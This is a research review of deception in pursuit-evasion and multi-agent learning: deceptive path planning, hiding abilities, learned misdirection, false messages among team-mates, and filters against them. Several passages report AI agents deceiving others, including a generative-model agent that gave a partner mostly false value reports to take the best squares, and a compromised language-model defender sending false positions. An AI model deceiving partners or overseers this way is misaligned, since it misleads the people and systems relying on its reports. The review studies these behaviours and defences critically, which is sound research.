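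Rostobaya and colleagues prove that a step towards the false goal never helps the Mover against this Eater. In one of their examples, the Mover loses four bananas if it makes its ambiguous steps first, five if it makes its explicit steps first and six if it heads for the false goal first. If the goals start equally far away and the Mover makes its ambiguous steps first, each of those steps saves it half a banana compared with playing against an Eater that knows the true goal.

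The proof relies on a very cautious Eater that has no beliefs about which goal is true, so nobody can give it a false one. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) replaces this Eater with a defender that knows how likely each goal is and maximises its expected utility. The paper also extends the game from open grids to any graph.

Suppose goal A has a 60% chance of being the true one and goal B 40%. At equilibrium, the defender watches whether the attacker gets closer to A than it has been before. If a step of length 2 brings the attacker 1 closer than its previous best, the defender sends its resources to A with probability 1/2, and otherwise to B. An attacker bound for A then faces expected resources equal to its initial distance from A on any route that avoids B. Taking a longer such route to deceive the defender therefore neither helps nor hurts the attacker.

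Attackers bound for B benefit from starting on a path that attackers bound for A also take. One third of the attackers bound for A leave this path early, and the other two thirds leave it later. Between those two points, 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of all attackers are on the path to A and 0.4 are on it to B, so the defender considers the two goals equally likely. Once the rest of the attackers bound for A have left, the defender can tell that anyone still on the path is bound for B.

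In one 10-by-10 example with obstacles, the defender places an average of 15 units against attackers bound for A. Its overall average is 11.4, which implies an average of only 6 against attackers bound for B. A defender that assumes attackers try to take efficient routes does slightly worse, averaging 11.

Rostobaya and colleagues also tested two simpler kinds of deception on randomly generated 20-by-20 maps. Attackers that exaggerated by heading for the false goal did worst. Those that only tried to keep both goals equally plausible did better, but not as well as those that followed the equilibrium. Exaggeration again seems less useful than ambiguity, although some equilibrium paths in this game include a detour towards the false goal.

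### Hiding an ability until it matters

An evader may also hide what it can do. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) studies an attacker that approaches a turret and may have reason to move slowly at first to hide its true speed. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) gives the pedestrian in Isaacs's game two possible speeds and finds starting positions from which the pedestrian gains by deceiving the driver. But a fast evader gains nothing from its speed if it never uses it, so it has to decide when to stop pretending to be slow.

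Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, calculate when deception should stop. They object that some earlier work built deception into the players' objectives by rewarding ambiguous paths. One such study, *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019), simulates a drone bound for either Normandy or Calais. The more deceptive its path, the more it heads towards the wrong target early on, which it must trade off against ending close to the true one. Milzman and Maity's model does not reward ambiguity, so deception appears only if it improves the result of the chase.

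The players move according to

ẋ = Ax + B¹u¹ + B²(θ)u²

where x contains both players' positions, u¹ and u² are the efforts of the pursuer and the evader, and θ is the evader's type, one of two possibilities. The matrices A, B¹ and B² determine how positions and efforts turn into motion. The pursuer minimises a cost made up of squared distances and squared efforts, and the evader maximises it. "Linear-quadratic" refers to the linear equation of motion and the squared terms in the cost.

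The pursuer knows how likely each type is, but not which one it faces. It sees all positions and velocities exactly, but not the evader's effort. An evader of one type can therefore pass for the other by adjusting its effort to match the other's motion. As soon as the two types would move differently, the pursuer knows which one it faces.

Milzman and Maity prove that any equilibrium of this game has two phases. Both types move identically until a revelation time s, and then both players act on full information. The best s comes from working backwards:

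1. For each type, calculate the result of the fully informed game from time s onwards.
2. Average the two results, weighted by how likely each type is.
3. Solve the first phase as an ordinary game that ends at s with this average as its final cost. The evader's effort also counts at its average over the two types.
4. Repeat for other values of s and choose the one that is best for the evader.

In the pursuit example, the evader moves 1.5 times as effectively along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer doesn't know which axis the evader favours. Over ten units of time, the strength of the pursuer's control falls from about 1.0 to 0.2, while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the change centred on time 5. The evader tries to end as far from the pursuer as possible.

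Milzman and Maity tried four versions, from a gradual change to an abrupt one. In all of them, the evader did best by hiding its favoured axis for a while and then revealing it. The more abrupt the change, the closer the best revelation time was to 5 and the more the evader gained by hiding. This is probably because a weak evader has little use for its better axis and so loses little by hiding it, while the pursuer doesn't know which way the evader moves best during the period when the pursuer is strongest. Once the evader is strong, it loses more by hiding the axis than it gains.

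During the first phase the pursuer still thinks both types equally likely, which is correct given what it has seen, so the evader is withholding information rather than creating a false belief. Milzman and Maity judge the plan by its average result before the evader learns its type. An evader that already knows its type might do better by breaking the plan, a possibility they leave for later work. Their method finds candidate equilibria but doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Real pursuers would also see the evader's motion less exactly than in the model, so a small difference in motion might not reveal the evader's type at once.

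### Meeting the same opponent again

If the players meet repeatedly, the pursuer can learn how often the evader feints. Suppose the two-exit pursuer starts as if it had already seen nine honest leans and one feint. After every game, it learns which exit the evader was bound for and updates its count. It follows the lean while feints make up less than half of the count, and otherwise goes the opposite way.

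An evader that always feints does well for eight games. The count is then nine honest leans and nine feints, and the pursuer starts going the opposite way from each lean. The table compares this evader with three others over 20 games.

| The evader's plan | Expected escapes in 20 games |
|---|---|
| Always feint | 7.6 |
| Feint half the time at random | 10 |
| Feint eight times, then half the time at random | 12.4 |
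| Feint eight times, then alternate honest leans and feints | 16.6 |

The last plan relies on knowing how the pursuer learns. When honest leans and feints are tied, the pursuer goes opposite to the lean, so the evader leans honestly. This puts honest leans one ahead, so the pursuer follows the next lean, and the evader feints. A learning pursuer is therefore vulnerable if the evader can predict what it will learn. It can protect itself by following each lean at random with probability 4/7, which limits the evader to ten escapes.

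In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem with neural networks. An agent crosses a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares to one of five possible goals. An observer sees the first 40–60% of its path and estimates how likely each goal is. After each game, the observer learns the full path and the true goal and updates its network, while the agent learns what the observer predicted. They play 400 games in a row.

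The observer had first trained on direct, honest paths, so an agent using a standard method that keeps several goals plausible fooled it well early on. But the agent kept taking much the same paths, and the observer learned to recognise them. A second kind of agent adjusted its policy after every game to make the observer's last prediction less accurate. It also did worse over time, because the observer had changed again by the time the agent adapted to it. Cao and colleagues call this problem adaptation lag.

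The paper's own method, DeMP, adjusts the policy after every game too, and every second game it also changes the starting point for later adjustments to help the agent adapt to an observer that keeps learning. In the experiments, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability with DeMP than with any other method throughout the 400 games, although DeMP's agent took slightly longer paths.

Cao and colleagues argue that DeMP works by anticipating how the observer will learn. Their proof relies on a second-order term in the update, but their experiments used a simplified update that drops second-order terms to save computation. DeMP's paths were also much more varied than those of the agent that adjusted only after each game. Variety alone makes an observer's past experience less useful, so the results don't establish that DeMP works because of anticipation.

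The measure of success also doesn't show what the observer believed. An observer that gives the true goal a probability of 20% may consider all five goals equally likely, or it may be fairly sure of a wrong one. DeMP rewards the agent for lowering the probability of the true goal, but it also pushes the observer's prediction towards equal probabilities for all five. Much of its success could therefore come from hiding the destination rather than suggesting a false one.

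In a final test, Cao and colleagues added pursuers, called pirates, that take the shortest route to whichever goal the observer considers most likely. The researchers took agents and observers that had played 50, 200 or 400 games together and ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often when the observer had more experience. They caught DeMP's agent least often at each stage, and its capture rate rose most slowly, but the observer still improved against it.

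## Do learning agents mislead their opponents, or are they only hard to predict?

An opponent can guess wrong because an evader moves at random, because it hides where it is going, or because it makes the opponent believe something specific that is false. Only the last fits this report's definition of a false signal, but all three can look like clever deception in a recording of a single chase. In the repeated games that Cao and colleagues studied, the agent kept an observer from recognising its true goal, though it may have done so mostly by leaving the observer unsure.

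Suppose an evader is bound for an exit in the east, and a pursuer at first considers an exit in the west equally likely.

| What the evader does | Can the pursuer predict its next step? | Pursuer's belief that it will leave in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a random direction each time | No | Stays near 50% |
| Walks north, midway between the exits | Yes | Stays at 50% |
| Walks west, then doubles back | Yes, until it turns | Rises, perhaps to 90% |

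An evader that creates a false belief in its pursuer has to be fairly predictable at first, because the pursuer must see a pattern before drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Rewarding an agent for being hard to predict could therefore discourage this kind of deception.

To show that an evader moves at random, an experimenter has to try strong predictors as well as weak ones. If the evader chooses among four directions with equal probability, no predictor can be right more than 25% of the time in the long run. If a simple predictor is right 40% of the time and a larger one 95%, the evader's movement is complicated but not random.

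Showing that an evader hides its goal requires an observer that knows the evader's habits. If the evader is hiding its goal, the probability this observer assigns to each goal should stay close to its starting value until late in the game. An observer without that knowledge may be unsure only because it is bad at recognising goals.

Showing that an evader misleads its opponent takes more evidence than showing that it is hard to predict. The opponent must come to consider a particular false possibility more likely than it did at the start and act on that belief, and the evader must gain as a result. One wrong guess is weak evidence, because an observer that is only unsure will also guess wrong sometimes. But if, over many games, an observer picks the right one of two equally likely exits only 20% of the time, the evader is probably misleading it, since random guesses would be right about half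 the time.

### A false belief about speed

*Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* contains a case that meets all these conditions, although its strategies are calculated rather than learned. The pedestrian can move at 0.2 or 0.3 times the car's speed. The driver assumes the highest speed it has seen so far is the pedestrian's limit.

When the pedestrian starts at certain positions to the side of the car, the driver's best first move depends on the pedestrian's top speed. The car should turn straight towards the slower pedestrian, but should first turn away from the faster one to make room and then come round. If the faster pedestrian starts slowly, the driver turns towards it. When it then speeds up, the car is badly placed and has to make room. In the example, the driver takes 20 seconds to catch this pedestrian, compared with 17 seconds if it moves at full speed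 from the start.

The driver's belief is easy to check because the model defines it. The paper also proves that the pedestrian loses ground and gains nothing by starting slowly if the car should turn straight towards it at either speed.

### Protean behaviour

Biologists call behaviour protean if its unpredictability helps the animal. Miller and Cliff (1994), in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I*, give the example of a rabbit that always takes the shortest escape route. A fox can learn to predict that route, so the rabbit does better if it varies its path. Many animals run directly away while a threat is distant, zigzag when it begins to catch up, and convulse if it catches them.

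Miller and Cliff cite an experiment on moths and bats in which moths that tumble erratically had a 40% higher escape rate per encounter than moths that don't. The moths belonged to different species, so other differences may have contributed. Tumbling can work without suggesting any particular wrong direction, because the bat can't tell where the moth will go next.

Artificial agents can also evolve to be unpredictable. Floreano and Nolfi, in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, evolved the controllers of simulated robots that chased and fled from each other. *Adaptive Behavior in Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, another version of the study, reports that the evaders, which could move twice as fast as the pursuers, used noise in their controllers to take random paths. The pursuers, which had better vision, benefited more from controllers that changed in a consistent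 direction during a robot's life.

### Sharks and Minnows

*Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)* (Shymanski, Nivison and Sen, 2026) rewarded an evader directly for being hard to predict. In its game, Sharks and Minnows, the evader starts at one wall of an arena and tries to reach the opposite wall, where the pursuer starts. Neither player can turn sharply, and a player that hits any other wall is out.

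After each training game, a separate program, the surrogate, learned from part of the game which action the evader took in each situation. It then tried to predict the evader's actions in other parts of the same game. The evader's final reward was

R = [(1 − λ)R_task + λ(1 − 2A)] (H − T)

where A is the share of actions the surrogate predicted closely enough, and λ is the weight on being hard to predict. R_task is 1 if the evader reaches the wall, 0 if it only survives and −1 if it dies. H is the maximum number of steps and T the number the game took, so finishing early makes the reward or penalty larger.

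With λ = 0.5, an evader that reaches the wall gets 0.2 in the square brackets if the surrogate predicts 80% of its actions. If the surrogate predicts only 30%, the evader gets 0.7, which makes the same escape worth 3.5 times as much.

Shymanski and colleagues first trained an evader against increasingly fast pursuers. They then continued its training with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and saved seven versions at each setting, for 28 models in total. They tested each model in 300 games with random starting positions against a pursuer of equal speed. Evaders trained with λ = 0.5 best balanced winning with being hard to predict. Those with a higher λ were hard to predict but won less consistently.

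Randomness alone does not seem to explain why the evader trained with λ = 0.5 was hard to predict. Shymanski and colleagues added noise to the actions of the evader trained with λ = 0 until they were as random on average as those of the λ = 0.5 evader, but the noisy evader was still much easier to predict. Among games played by evaders with the same λ, the randomness of the actions had almost no relation to how well the surrogate predicted the evader. The behaviour of the λ = 0.5 evader therefore seems to have a pattern that the surrogate missed.

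A better predictor might have found that pattern. The surrogate was a regression tree that applied at most seven yes-or-no tests to the current situation, so it could sort situations into at most 2⁷ = 128 groups. It predicted the same action for every situation in a group. In one recorded game, the evader trained with λ = 0.5 heads briefly towards the pursuer, weaves gently from side to side and slips past. A predictor that also used the last few steps could probably predict a regular weave. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper or adaptive surrogates could change the results substantially.

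The pursuer followed a fixed rule, always heading for the evader's current position. It made no predictions, so unpredictability could not in itself help the evader. It also had no beliefs about the evader's plans, and the evader's destination was not hidden. Low predictability in this game is therefore not evidence that an opponent held a false belief.

The evader trained with λ = 0 had no reward for being hard to predict, but in a recorded game it still drew the pursuer inwards before turning towards the wall. This simple kind of luring can apparently arise from the aim of escaping. A pursuer that always heads for the evader's current position is easy to lead around without deception.

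Shymanski and colleagues also used a grid game in which the opponent did respond to the agent's past movement, by placing obstacles in the directions it had taken most often. The agent tried to reach a goal that the opponent didn't know. Unpredictability can help the agent here, and the best balance came at λ = 0.8. But they again measured how well a tree predicted the agent's next move, not where the opponent expected the agent to go.

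### Hiding a target

Ambiguity and exaggeration are easy to tell apart in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), where the false goal moves. An agent that aims for ambiguity follows the shifting line midway between the two goals before turning to the true one, while an agent that aims for exaggeration heads for the false goal first. The designer chooses the aim, so the example doesn't show which one a learning agent would adopt.

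*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes an early experiment with learning agents, called physical deception. A team knows which of several landmarks is the target, and a lone opponent tries to reach the target without knowing which it is. The team's reward is higher the closer its nearest member is to the target, and lower the closer the opponent is. With two landmarks, teams with centralised training learned to cover both about 94% of the time. An opponent trained with DDPG, which uses only an agent's own observations and actions, reached the target in 16.4% of games.

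This is well below the 50% that guessing would give if the opponent always went to one landmark or the other. But the opponent may also have failed by hesitating between them, so it would help to know how often it chose the wrong one. Placing a team member at each landmark hides the target by giving the opponent no reason to prefer either. The team was rewarded for keeping the opponent away from the target, but not for giving it a false belief.

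Hiding the target also required teamwork, because one agent had to go to a landmark with no value of its own. Teams trained with DDPG did not learn this reliably. In a recorded game, one of their agents went straight to the target and the opponent followed it. These teams never deceived an opponent that had centralised training.

### The robber and the police officer

In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained both sides in a game much like the one with the Eater and the Mover. A robber crosses a seven-by-seven grid to an exit it has already chosen. After each step, a police officer who doesn't know the choice sends one unit of reinforcements to one exit, where it stays. The robber wants to find as few units as possible at its exit.

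The robber received a large bonus for reaching its exit. It lost points for reinforcements that had recently been there, for time, and for hitting obstacles or the edge of the grid. The time penalty grew with every step. Mareddy and Maity gave the robber no points for approaching a fake exit, so any deception had to come from the aim of leaving quickly through a lightly guarded exit.

The officer earned points for sending units to the exit the robber had just stepped towards. If a step brought the robber closer to several exits, the officer earned the most by choosing the one with the lowest sum of remaining distance and units already there, as the Eater does. It also earned a bonus for ignoring exits the robber had already visited. Apart from this bonus, its reward didn't depend on which exit was the true one. Its training therefore taught it to read the robber's steps in a particular way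 and didn't correct that reading when it was wrong.

Mareddy and Maity measured the percentage of reinforcements that the officer sent to fake exits. They compared the learned robber with one that took the shortest path and one that always visited a fake exit first. The table gives the results against the trained officer.

| Environment | Shortest path | Fake exit first | Learned robber |
|---|---|---|---|
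| Two exits | 28.6% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Four exits | 57.1% | 66.0% | 44.4% |
| Four exits, obstacles | 57.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Exits change every game | 53.1% | 64.0% | 40.3% |
| Exits change every game, obstacles | 52.8% | 60.2% | 72.3% |

Mareddy and Maity conclude that the robber learned to use visits to fake exits with great precision, but their figures don't support this well. In four of the six environments, the learned robber misdirected no more of the reinforcements than a robber that took the shortest path to its exit. It misdirected more in the other two, but both contained obstacles, and the shortest-path robber often ended its games early by colliding with them. With four exits and obstacles, a robber that simply visited a fake exit first did slightly better than the learned robber.

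The figures are also noisy. Mareddy and Maity tested the robbers against an officer that chose exits at random. With two exits, such an officer should send about 50% of its units to the fake one, whichever robber it faces, but the reported figures range from 28% to 64%. Only chance can explain that spread, and it could easily explain some of the other differences in the table too.

A higher percentage of misdirected units isn't always better for the robber. If the robber reaches its exit in seven steps and the officer misdirects 28.6% of the units, the robber finds five units guarding the exit. If it takes 12 steps by way of a fake exit and the officer misdirects 34%, it finds about eight.

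The learned robber may still have hidden its destination well. On an open grid, the robber's best path is a shortest path that begins with steps that could lead to more than one exit, so it doesn't need a detour. With two exits and no obstacles, a robber that followed the calculated equilibrium also misdirected 28.6% of the trained officer's units. The results are consistent with the learned robber hiding its exit, but they are poor evidence that it learned to suggest a false one.

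### Leading pursuers into collisions

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained evaders to make their pursuers crash into one another. The evaders, a team of simulated drones, try to reach a goal and slow down there while an equal number of pursuers defend it. The pursuers can manoeuvre harder, so an evader on its own rarely gets past one. Two pursuers that come within 20 centimetres of each other are both out of the game.

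Each pursuer sees only itself and its own target, while the evaders see everyone and know who is chasing whom. If two evaders with pursuers behind them fly towards each other and turn away at the last moment, the pursuers may collide.

The pursuers followed one of two fixed rules. Under pure pursuit, they steered according to the evader's current position and velocity. Under augmented proportional navigation, they also accounted for changes in the direction to the evader and for the evader's acceleration. Llanes and colleagues compared their evaders with others trained against only one pursuer or none. The table gives the percentage of evaders that reached the goal.

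| Evaders' training | Two against two, pure pursuit | Two against two, augmented | Four against four, pure pursuit | Four against four, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team against team | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| One against one | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| No pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

The cooperating evaders also did better than a guidance rule from earlier research, which got 79% of evaders to the goal in the two-against-two game with augmented pursuers. In that game, the learned evaders tried to bring the two pursuers together quickly. In the larger game, they moved in small groups and surrounded the pursuers, which bunched up and collided.

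Llanes and colleagues rewarded these collisions directly. In the two-against-two game, the evaders earned 30 points for each evader that reached the goal and 10 for each pursuer that crashed into another. The comparison teams had never trained against two pursuers at once, so they could not have learned this tactic. Training evaders against a full team of pursuers, without points for crashes, would show whether they can learn the tactic just by trying to reach the goal. They quite possibly would, since they have little chance of reaching it while the pursuers are still flying.

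The evaders manipulated the pursuers but didn't deceive them under the definition used here, because each pursuer was right about where its target was. Each crashed because it couldn't see its team-mate. Pursuers that could see and avoid one another might be much harder to defeat this way.

One tactic comes closer to a false signal. An augmented pursuer responds to its target's acceleration, so an evader can draw it upwards by briefly accelerating upwards. After a test flight with real drones, Llanes and colleagues suggested that their evaders had learned to exploit this. If so, evaders trained against augmented pursuers should make more of these vertical movements than evaders trained against pure pursuit, which doesn't use the target's acceleration.

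### Counter-deception

A pursuer that ignores an evader's intentions can't be misled about them, but it also can't anticipate the evader's moves. In Llanes and colleagues' four-against-four game, pursuers that used more information about the evaders' movement cut the evaders' success rate from 86% to 54%. In the two-against-two game, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

Mareddy and Maity's trained officer benefited from observing the robber's steps in the simpler environments. An officer that guesses at random sends an average of 50% of its units to fake exits when there are two exits, and 75% when there are four. Against the learned robber, the trained officer sent 28.6% and 44.4%. With four exits and obstacles, it did no better than guessing. Walking round an obstacle can take the robber towards a fake exit, so in that environment the direction of a single step is a poor guide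 to its destination.

When Mareddy and Maity removed the officer's ability to infer intent in the two-exit game, the share of misdirected units rose from 28.6% to 39.6%. An officer that followed the calculated equilibrium did slightly better than the trained one against every robber they tested. Learning is more useful where nobody has worked out an equilibrium, but it is also harder there to tell how far a trained officer is from the best possible play.

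Allowing for deception doesn't always improve a defender's results. On maps without obstacles, Rostobaya and colleagues' equilibrium defender did no better than one that expects the attacker to take an efficient route, because both took the same actions. In some positions, the attacker's best strategy was to go straight to its goal, so the defender had no deception to counter.

A pursuer can also try to estimate what its target is concealing. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Counter Deception* (2025) studies a target that conceals its preferences about energy use. The pursuer estimates these preferences with an unscented Kalman filter, which revises the estimate as new measurements arrive. It then adjusts its learned pursuit strategy to match. For this to work, the designer has to know in advance what kind of information the target may be hiding.

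In the game with the car and the pedestrian, a driver who always assumes that the pedestrian is fast avoids the trick but may take longer than necessary to capture a slow pedestrian. The car may turn away to make room when it should turn straight towards the pedestrian. A driver who trusts a deceptive pedestrian also loses time.

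## What happens when a team-mate's signals may be false?

One team-mate with different aims can do a lot of damage. A pursuer can safely ignore messages it knows come from the evader, but if it ignores its team-mates' messages, it loses the benefits of communication. A pursuer that has trained only with honest partners has also had no reason to learn to doubt them.

The damage from false signals probably depends on how much the team relies on the team-mate sending them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that, in one learned communication system, 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. They retrained teams while an adversary blocked the most important channels, which made the agents spread their communication more evenly. However, the adversary didn't falsify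 messages. A false message is harder to deal with than a blocked one because the receiver doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### One false report among three

Suppose three pursuers report that the evader is at 10, 11 and 40 metres along a corridor, and only the third is lying. The mean of the reports is 20.3, which is far from the evader, but the median is 11. The liar could move the mean to 30 by reporting 69, but no report could move the median outside the range from 10 to 11.

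If the second pursuer also lies and reports 41, the reports are 10, 40 and 41, and the median is 40. The median is reliable only if fewer than half of the reports are false.

If all three pursuers are honest and make independent, normally distributed errors of similar size, the median's typical error is about 16% larger than the mean's. The difference is greater when honest pursuers can see different things. Suppose the first two pursuers saw the evader near 10 some time ago, and the third can see it at 40 now. The reports are again 10, 11 and 40, but this time the unusual one is correct and the median discards it. Pursuers communicate partly because one may see what the others can't, so a rule that discounts unusual reports can lose the most useful ones.

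### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Agents can learn to send manipulative messages without being rewarded for harming others. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained teams of agents to cooperate and communicate. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they let the others learn again.

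None of the three tasks was a pursuit game. In the coverage task, six agents explored a grid and earned a reward for each square no agent had visited before. The split version rewarded only squares on one side of the grid. In path planning, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in one another's way. The table gives the average reward of the cooperative agents.

| Task | Everyone cooperates | Self-interested agent, silent | Self-interested agent, sending messages | After the others adapt |
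|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The silent agent shows how much harm selfish movement causes on its own. In path planning, selfish movement made almost no difference, so nearly all of the harm came from the messages. The self-interested agent benefited greatly from sending them. In the coverage task, it earned 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without.

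Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network on cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what those agents saw. The network was much less accurate on the self-interested agent's messages, so these probably misled the other agents about what the sender saw. Since the sender also gained, the messages seem to meet the definition of a false signal.

Once the others had adapted, the self-interested agent earned less in all three tasks than it had when silent. But it could not adapt in turn, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave joint training of both sides to later work. The result shows that a team can learn to resist a particular liar with a fixed policy, which is easier than resisting one that keeps learning.

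More recent agents based on generative models can also mislead a partner. In an experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told another how much each square on a grid was worth, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one example, it understated the value of the best squares and overstated the value of mediocre ones. Its partner chose the mediocre squares and left the best ones for the first agent.

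### False messages during a chase

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem in a pursuit game. Three pursuers hunted six randomly moving evaders on a seven-by-seven board. Each pursuer could see only the squares next to it, and at least two had to attack an evader together to capture it. After the team had learned to communicate, the researchers picked one pursuer at random and trained it to alter its messages so that the team earned less. This pursuer kept its old rule for choosing moves, which made it harder to detect.

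Random changes to the messages did little harm, but as the liar learned, the team's reward fell by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed attacks. Without penalties, the reward came only from captures, so the team caught about 40% fewer evaders. The researchers stopped training the liar when the reward reached a preset level, and a liar with more training might have done more damage.

They then added a filter with two parts: a detector that estimates how likely each message is to be false, and a second network that replaces suspicious messages with estimates of the originals. The filter brought the team's reward back close to its original level. However, they trained the filter against a liar whose policy stayed fixed, and they used labels showing which messages were false. When they froze the filter and trained the liar again, the reward fell by about 30% without penalties and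 20% with them.

To prepare the filter to face adaptive liars, Xue and colleagues trained it against a growing collection of them. Compared with ordinary training of a single filter, this raised the expected reward from 40.74 to 41.75 in the version without penalties and from 31.91 to 35.38 in the version with them. These gains are small next to the damage an adaptive liar can do.

Attackers can also alter messages on their way to an honest pursuer. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) assumes an attacker that knows the receiver's neural network and can calculate which messages most affect the receiver's decision. In almost all the paper's tests, which included a pursuit game, altering those messages did at least as much damage as altering randomly chosen ones.

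A malicious pursuer can also do harm by how it moves. In *Multiplayer Pursuit-Evasion Differential Games With Malicious Pursuers*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022) model "greedy", "lazy" and "traitorous" pursuers by changing two factors in what a pursuer tries to optimise. They derive an equilibrium between healthy pursuers, malicious pursuers and evaders, and calculate a "minimal pursuit coefficient" that measures how much the malicious pursuers affect the capture time. Such equilibria normally assume that the players know one another's aims, so the healthy pursuers can allow for a traitor from the start. Xue and colleagues' pursuers, by contrast, had to work out which messages to believe.

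### Checking messages against each other

Agents can check whether messages are consistent, instead of learning what a particular liar's messages look like. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) take this approach in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*. Agents close together should see related things, so their method learns how closely two agents' observations should match, given their positions. Each agent uses this to calculate the probability that a neighbour is truthful, and weights the neighbour's messages accordingly.

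They tested the method on six agents exploring a grid. The table gives the area the whole team covered, as a percentage of what a fully cooperative team covers in the same time.

| Team | Area covered |
|---|---|
| All honest, with confidence weights | About 100% |
| All honest, with a median filter | 71% |
| One liar, no filter | 64% |
| One liar that doesn't know about the weights, with confidence weights | 92% |
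| One liar trained against the weights, with confidence weights | 80% |

The median filter reduced an honest team's performance almost as much as a liar reduced an unprotected team's. Part of this loss may have occurred because Mitchell and colleagues added the filter to a team that had learned to combine messages by adding them up. A team trained with the median from the beginning might have done better. The confidence weights barely reduced an honest team's performance, but they were much less effective against a liar that had trained against them.

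The method also depends on a good estimate of how many agents might be lying. In another test, eight agents each saw a small part of a picture and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the method allowed for at most one liar, the agents were right 77% of the time with one liar present and 58% with two. Allowing for two liars raised accuracy with two present to 75%. Like the median, the method fails when there are more liars than it can allow for.

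A stricter response is to ignore suspicious agents altogether. *BARD-MARL* (2026) describes this approach for networks of traffic lights. A detector scores each agent's behaviour, and the system can cut links to the agents it flags. If it flags an honest agent by mistake, the others lose all the information that agent could have sent.

### Teams of language models

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested false reports in a game where four defenders, controlled by language models, protect a region from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. One defender is compromised. Once it has seen an intruder, it reports that intruder as 10 units further from the region than it really is, in an arena 100 units wide.

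The researchers compared teams in which a commander assigned all the tasks, the defenders bid for tasks in an auction, or each defender chose its own task independently. False reports raised the share of games in which an intruder got through by 12 percentage points with a commander, 5 with an auction and 3 with independent defenders. With only 60 games per team, all three differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the increase with a commander, for example, runs from −4 to +27 points.

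The commander's ability had a clearer effect. With false reports, intruders got through in 22 of 60 games under a weaker model and in 4 of 60 under a stronger one. The stronger commander may have noticed that some reports were inconsistent, or just assigned tasks better. It also did better when all reports were honest, letting intruders through in 8 games compared with 15.

The compromised defender was never the commander. This is a considerable limitation because, although a false report can mislead a commander, a compromised commander could send every defender to the wrong place.

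For comparison, when Ullah and colleagues also made the network lose 30% of messages at random, the share of games with a breach changed by at most 2 percentage points. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) finds that a team of interceptors succeeded more than 80% of the time with up to 60% of messages lost. They could fall back on stored formations and their own predictions of the target's path. Agents can prepare such fallbacks for missing messages because they know when nothing has arrived.

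### When nobody knows who is on which side

In the games so far, the liar joined a team that shared a known goal. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game in which most players don't know who is on their side. The main version has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue team must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. Red must find the general and shoot him, and green earns points by cutting wood. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The players can't send messages, so they have to judge one another by their actions.

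In some training runs, red received a bonus for hiding its role. For an action a, the bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ P(z) π_z(a)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier from team z would take this action in the same situation, P(z) is the probability the observer assigns to the soldier being on team z, and the sum runs over the three teams. The action multiplies a rational observer's belief that the soldier is red by ρ.

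A blue soldier knows that three of the other five players are blue, one is green and one is red, so it starts with a 20% belief that each of them is red. If a red soldier would shoot in some situation with probability 0.5, and a blue or green one with probability 0.1, shooting gives ρ = 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8. The blue soldier's belief that the shooter is red rises to 56%, and the red soldier loses about 1 point. If the red soldier instead does something that blue soldiers do half the time and red and green ones do a tenth of the time, ρ is about 0.29. The blue soldier's belief then falls to 6%, and the red soldier gains about 1.2 points.

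Red has to estimate all this from the observer's point of view. Shooting at the general would give red away if the observer thinks red can see the general, but perhaps not if the observer thinks red was shooting at nothing. During training, a separate part of red's network learned to predict what the others believed about red.

By the end of training, blue soldiers gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, because they calculate that guessing from the team sizes would score 0.659. The evidence for this is weak, because 0.659 is within the 0.08 margin of error on 0.617, and the baseline itself seems too high. With these team sizes, the kind of average they use comes to about 0.45.

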